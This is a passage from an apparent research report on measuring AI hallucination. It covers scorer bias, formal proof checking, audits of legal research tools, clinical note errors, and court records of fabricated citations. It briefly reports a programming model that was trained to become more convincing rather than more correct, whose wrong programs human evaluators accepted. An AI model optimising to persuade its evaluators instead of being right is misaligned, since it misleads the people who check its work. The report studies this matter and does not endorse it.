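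Counting both the answers a method repairs (R) and those it spoils (S) also shows whether the net gain, R − S, is larger than chance would produce. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about √(R + S). If a method repairs 60 answers and spoils 40 in a test of 1,000 questions, the net gain is 20 answers, or two percentage points, and the typical chance difference is 10. A method that repairs 30 and spoils 10 has the same net gain, but the chance difference is only about 6, so the evidence that it helps is stronger. The second method is also safer for users who already rely on the correct answers, because it spoils fewer of them.

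Expert checking has to cover answers from both methods. The formula at the start of this section can be turned round to estimate true accuracy from a biased scorer:

a = (measured accuracy − f) / (s − f)

In that example, the new method has a measured accuracy of 75% and a true f of 45%, so its actual accuracy is 60%. A researcher who estimated f only from the old method's answers would use 20% and get 73%, which would make the new method look like a large improvement. The experts should not know which method produced an answer, and they need enough time to open the sources.

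They also need a third label besides "supported" and "unsupported". Yu and colleagues point out that if a task requires support from a supplied document, a missing passage is enough to show an error. In an open search, failing to find a source does not show that a claim is false, so the right label may be "unknown". They add that showing a model's reasoning can change how often it abstains, so a fair comparison should also keep the way reasoning is displayed the same.

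### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal mathematics avoids most of these problems. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that reads a theorem and its proof in a precise language and accepts the proof only if each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results under fixed rules. It ignores explanatory comments, so a confident tone or a longer explanation cannot make an invalid step pass. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs of several famous open problems that passed such checks.

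A proof checker has an f of essentially zero, which makes repeated attempts far more valuable. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent try, 500 tries give it a 99.3% chance of finding at least one valid proof, and the checker will identify it. If human evaluators judged the attempts instead and accepted 48% of the wrong ones, as Wen and colleagues' students did with the trained model's programs, only about 2% of the attempts they accepted would be valid, even if they accepted every valid one.

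Additional reasoning therefore clearly helps here. A theorem can be derived without new information about the world, so a longer search can find a proof. Abstention and fluency cannot inflate the number of accepted proofs, so each new accepted proof is a gain in correctness.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the problem they meant. A model could validly prove a theorem that contains an unintended assumption, and the checker would accept the proof. But reading one statement and its definitions is usually much easier than checking hundreds of pages of argument.

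Few professional questions allow this kind of check. Software tests come fairly close, and when Wen and colleagues trained a programming model on a full set of them, it became more correct instead of more convincing. In a legal brief, a program can check whether a cited case exists, compare a quotation with the judgment and calculate the time between two dates. But it has no fixed rule for deciding whether the case supports the lawyer's argument, so a person still has to read the case.

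## Errors in legal and medical work

Evidence about AI errors in law and medicine comes from tests and from mistakes people discover in finished work. In a test, researchers choose the questions and experts mark the answers, which gives an error rate for one product at one time. The mistakes discovered in finished work show that professionals have acted on false statements from AI, but not how often.

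### Legal research tools

Companies that sell legal research software promised early on that retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) would solve the problem of hallucination. In RAG, a program searches a database, in this case the company's own, for documents that seem relevant and gives them to the model along with the question. In 2024 LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" on this basis.

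In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested such claims on one product from LexisNexis and two from Thomson Reuters. They wrote more than 200 questions and registered them in advance, so they could not later drop those with inconvenient results. The questions were a mix of general research questions, questions whose answers depend on place or date, questions with a false premise, and simple factual questions about cases. The researchers read every response themselves and counted it as hallucinated if it contained incorrect information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement, so their definition covers both factuality and source faithfulness. They counted a response as incomplete if it declined to answer or gave no proper source.

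The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | 18% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | 25% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | under 23% | about 17% | over 60% | over 42% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about equally often, but Lexis+ AI gave roughly three times as many accurate answers. Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate was this low because it didn't give complete answers to most questions. Its complete answers were about as likely to be wrong as Westlaw's. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a legal database.

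Retrieval can fail even when every document in the database is real. In a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A search for similar text will readily find *Casey*, but whether a decision still applies depends on later decisions and on which court is hearing the case. Magesh and colleagues add that a model may have been trained on far more text about a general rule than about its exceptions, and may follow that training even when the retrieved document describes the exception. Context-aware decoding is meant to resolve conflicts between training and retrieved text, but it can't help if the search returns the wrong document.

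The audit covers products from the first half of 2024, but people still cite its results as current. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) uses the present tense to report rates of 17% to 33% for legal research systems, citing the 2025 journal version of the audit. Delays like this are common. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 published comparisons of language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the comparison appeared online. Of the comparisons published in 2026, 69% tested models that were at least a year old.

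Newer evidence concerns different products and tasks, so it can't show how far the 2024 rates have fallen. In HalluHard, the strongest models with web search still failed the citation checks on about a third of their legal claims. Harvey, the legal AI company, recently tested AI-written briefs, and Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. An unnecessary concession can lose a case without containing a false statement, so a hallucination rate would not include it.

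Commercial tools also continue to appear in court orders. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the appeals court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

### A trial with law students

An audit of an AI tool doesn't test how people use it. A lawyer might catch the tool's errors, or might trust it too much and do worse work. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which upper-level law students completed six legal tasks using OpenAI's o1-preview (an early reasoning model), Vincent AI (a legal tool that retrieves sources), or no AI.

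Both o1-preview and Vincent improved the quality of the students' work. They also raised productivity significantly in five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and by 38% to 115% with Vincent. The reasoning model, o1-preview, made the students' analysis deeper but also introduced some hallucinations. Students who used Vincent produced about as many hallucinations as students who used no AI.

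This result is expected given the distinction between derivable and arbitrary facts. A model can reason its way to a better argument from the facts of a dispute, but it has to recall or look up the name of a supporting case. However, the trial does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two products had different underlying models and different access to legal sources. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest combining reasoning with retrieval, which many products have since done.

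The trial also shows why a quality grade can't substitute for a hallucination rate. An examiner may reasonably grade a memo with excellent analysis and one invented case above a dull memo with none, but a judge who finds the invented case may sanction the lawyer, however good the analysis is.

The productivity gains are evidence against Yuvaraj's argument that verification cancels out most of the time AI saves. This evidence is not conclusive, because the students had no client and did not have to sign a court filing. A lawyer who must open and read every cited case would save less time than the students did.

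### Clinical notes and planted errors

Many doctors now use software that turns a recorded consultation into a clinical note. Reviewers can check the note against the recording for unsupported additions and omissions. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, had clinicians check 450 notes this way. They classed an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

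| Type of error | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentence in a note | 12,999 | 191 (1.47%) | 84 |
| Sentence from the consultation missing from the note | 49,590 | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 |

The two percentages have different denominators, so the counts are easier to compare. There were more than three major omissions for every major hallucination, although 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of omissions. A program that wrote shorter notes could lower its hallucination rate and still do more harm by leaving out an allergy or a change of dose.

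The notes averaged 29 sentences, so a rate of 1.47% per sentence works out at roughly one hallucinated sentence for every two or three notes, and one major hallucination for every five. The figures pool 18 combinations of prompts and workflows, including some poor ones, and Asgari and colleagues reduced the number of major errors by changing the prompts.

Other tests put false information in the question. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Communications Medicine*, wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one made-up laboratory test, physical sign or disease. They counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the made-up detail instead of questioning it. On average, the six models tested did so in 66% of cases. A prompt meant to prevent this lowered the average to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always output the most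 likely next token, made no significant difference.

A real patient file could contain a similar error if someone mistyped the name of a test. The models in this experiment are now old, but in PHANTOMBENCH's tests of invented events, a question's wording could also lead a model to accept a false premise. Before adopting the cautious prompt, a hospital would want to know how often it makes a model doubt a real but unusual finding.

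*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models* (2025) tested 11 models on seven tasks involving medical reasoning and finding medical information. Asking a model to reason step by step significantly reduced hallucination in 86.4% of the comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of responses without hallucination rose from 87.6% to more than 97%. Steering has a much weaker record on medical questions, where targeted changes to neurons did no better than random ones.

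Physicians who audited the remaining errors attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events rather than missing knowledge, so further improvements in reasoning might help. But the study counts wrong answers on its tasks as hallucinations, so its results don't separate unsupported statements from ordinary errors. The results are also less relevant to long clinical notes, where a model can reason correctly about the diagnosis and still add an unsupported detail.

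The median rate of hallucination-free responses was 76.6% for general-purpose models and 51.3% for models specialised for medicine. The general models included much larger and stronger ones, so the result doesn't show that medical training is harmful, but it does mean a hospital should not assume that a product with "medical" in its name hallucinates less.

### Why diagnostic accuracy is a different measure

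In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, Microsoft tested its diagnostic system MAI-DxO against generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both could ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

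MAI-DxO's 17% error rate on the hard cases measures how often its diagnosis was wrong, not how often it hallucinated. If a patient's symptoms and test results all point to a common infection but the patient has a rare cancer, a system can report every result accurately, diagnose the infection, and be wrong without making up anything about the patient. Another system might reach the right diagnosis while citing a blood test that nobody ordered. Diagnostic accuracy counts the second answer as a success, although a doctor who copied the explanation into the patient's record would be adding a hallucination.

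To measure both, graders would have to mark the final diagnosis, check each supporting statement against the case file, and record when the system reported that it could not reach a diagnosis. Even then, the comparison with physicians would not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the system differs from a physician in nearly every respect. Ordering a test also supplies new information about the patient, which a model can't get by reasoning longer about the facts it already has.

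MAI-DxO's results are strong evidence that AI can help with difficult diagnoses. A hospital would need to test the system separately for writing notes or summarising research.

### Court records

The best-known case of AI hallucination in court is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers had limited access to a legal database and used ChatGPT to research their reply to a motion to dismiss. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with invented quotations and internal citations.

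When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more false citations. In June 2023 the judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, and ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000 and to send letters to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. According to Charlotin's summary in *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge imposed the penalty partly because the lawyers had "doubled down" instead of correcting the record. Asking ChatGPT for the full opinions only produced more text from the same source, although it had looked like a way to verify the cases.

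Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, maintains that database, the main international record of such decisions. It had 2,334 cases in November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. When Vaquill downloaded the data on 12 October, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases, or 68%, were from the United States. A press report, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), counted 35 countries in June, with Canada and Australia next after the United States. Charlotin says his US coverage is especially strong because court information is easier to get there, so the list is a poor guide to which country has the biggest problem.

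Published figures differ because the database keeps growing and some reports misread it. Voss gives 1,598 as the number of US cases in June, but that was close to the worldwide total at the time.

The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It doesn't cover every false citation, and an entry doesn't require a penalty. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction. People without a lawyer account for another 885 US entries.

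Lee (2026), a barrister, found a similar pattern in Britain in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. Lee provisionally classed 64% of the 100 entries as involving people who represented themselves and 18% as involving lawyers. The tracker includes suspected and disputed cases, and Lee warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI.

Consultants have made similar mistakes. Voss reports that in October 2025 Deloitte Australia refunded part of its fee of about AU$440,000 for a government review that contained invented academic citations and a made-up quotation. Christopher Rudge, an academic who knew the field, had noticed that some of the cited works did not exist. A reader from another field could easily have missed the invented citations.

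### What the counts leave out

None of these records gives an error rate. The number of recorded decisions depends on at least four things:

recorded decisions = filings × share written with AI × share of those with a hallucination × chance that a court notices and writes about it

Suppose there are a million filings, people use AI for 10% of them, 2% of those contain a hallucination, and courts write about one in ten. That gives 200 decisions. If AI use then triples while the hallucination rate halves, the number of decisions rises to 300, even though each filing written with AI has become half as likely to contain an error. (All of these numbers are invented.)

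The share of court filings written with AI is hard to measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study that used filings from Charlotin's database to adjust AI detectors for legal writing. Researchers found signs of AI drafting in almost none of the complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2022, and in more than a third in 2026. But one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same 2026 complaints, depending on its settings. Error rates for AI-drafted complaints calculated from those two figures would differ almost tenfold.

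Researchers can search all filings for false citations instead of relying on judges to notice them. Sobel, Liu and Park searched millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid case citations, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026).

One proposed reason for this is that people also make citation errors. If ordinary slips already make many citations invalid, a few thousand invented cases would hardly change the total. Invented cases can still do harm, because a judge can usually find a real case despite a mistyped page number but can't find one that never existed.

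The records also rarely identify the model. Vaquill found that only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers name a tool. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. Even when the tool is listed as "ChatGPT", readers can't tell which model wrote the text, whether thinking was on or whether the model could search. The database therefore can't show whether reasoning models cause fewer errors in practice.

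Recent figures suggest an improvement. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth as of late November. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools and doesn't think there are that many cases overall.

Some of the fall may disappear as more decisions come to light. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. But Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 at the end of 2025, so Charlotin seems to have added about 230 older cases since then. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way. Courts also take time to rule, so a decision from November may concern a brief written months earlier with an older model.

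### Why invented references persist

Laboratory tests support Charlotin's view that models have improved. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) used 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026 to rerun the tests behind 50 widely cited findings. In one of the original tests, from 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of its citations were fake. Given the same prompts, recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, rarely invented a citation, though some models still did.

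Queen and Zou call a finding expired if the trend across models has fallen to a fifth or less of the original effect. By that rule, 22 of the 50 findings have expired, including the one about fake citations. Another 17 have weakened, eight persist and three have become stronger. A fifth of 55% is 11%, so a problem can remain after the finding has expired. The newest models do much better than 11%, and Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets the results as showing that the best are at or near zero. But hallucination in specialised subjects has only weakened.

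In a harder test, reported in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked models without web search to supply it. The five models released in 2026 invented a reference in 35.3% of their responses.

Several differences could explain the gap. A model writing a literature review can choose well-known papers, whereas Topaz and colleagues asked for a reference that fit a particular passage and also required an identifier. In 50 of the 69 passages, the original reference was fabricated, so there may have been no obvious paper to name. The newest model they tested dates from May 2026, so they also did not test the latest models in the Stanford study.

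Abstention makes the results harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.8 invented references in the smallest share of responses, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it invented references 21.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented references in 13.0% of responses and almost never declined. At most 38% of Opus 4.8's responses can have named a real paper, compared with at least 76% of Sonnet 4.5's.

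Finding a real paper is also easier than describing it correctly, as the table shows for three models.

| Model | Real paper with a working identifier | Authors correct, as a share of those papers | Every detail correct, as a share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

The models typically named the first author correctly and made up the others. A hurried editor might not notice, because a search for the title would find the paper. Topaz and colleagues did not check whether the papers supported the passages, so even the last column may overstate how many references were usable.

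Invented references also appear in the medical literature. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that their rate in biomedical papers has risen more than twelvefold since 2023. That figure comes from an audit of 2.5 million papers by some of the same researchers. The audit can give a rate because the total number of papers checked is known, unlike the total for the court records. One paper on urinary surgery had 18 invented references out of 30.

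Filings can still contain invented cases even if the best models rarely produce them, because many people use weaker models. Someone without a lawyer may rely on a free chatbot, and some users don't choose a model at all. In an incident reported in November 2026, a senior prosecutor in England cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The reference came from an AI response during an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

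A low error rate can also produce many errors when use is widespread. If a model invents one citation in a thousand, about 2% of filings with 20 citations will contain at least one invented citation, or about 2,000 in every hundred thousand such filings. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier, so chances for error are probably growing.

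People could catch most invented cases by looking up the citations. Free Law Project, the non-profit where Hicks works, offers a free tool that checks citations against a collection of more than 18 million. Some lawyers still don't check, and better models may make checking seem less worthwhile. Someone who has checked several hundred citations without finding a fake may stop.

The remaining errors may also be harder to find. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, decided by a Delaware court on 13 November 2026, a lawyer's brief attributed fabricated quotations to real cases. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. Once he learned of the problem, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him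 to pay $2,500 himself. Checking only that the cited cases existed would not have caught the errors in either version of the brief.
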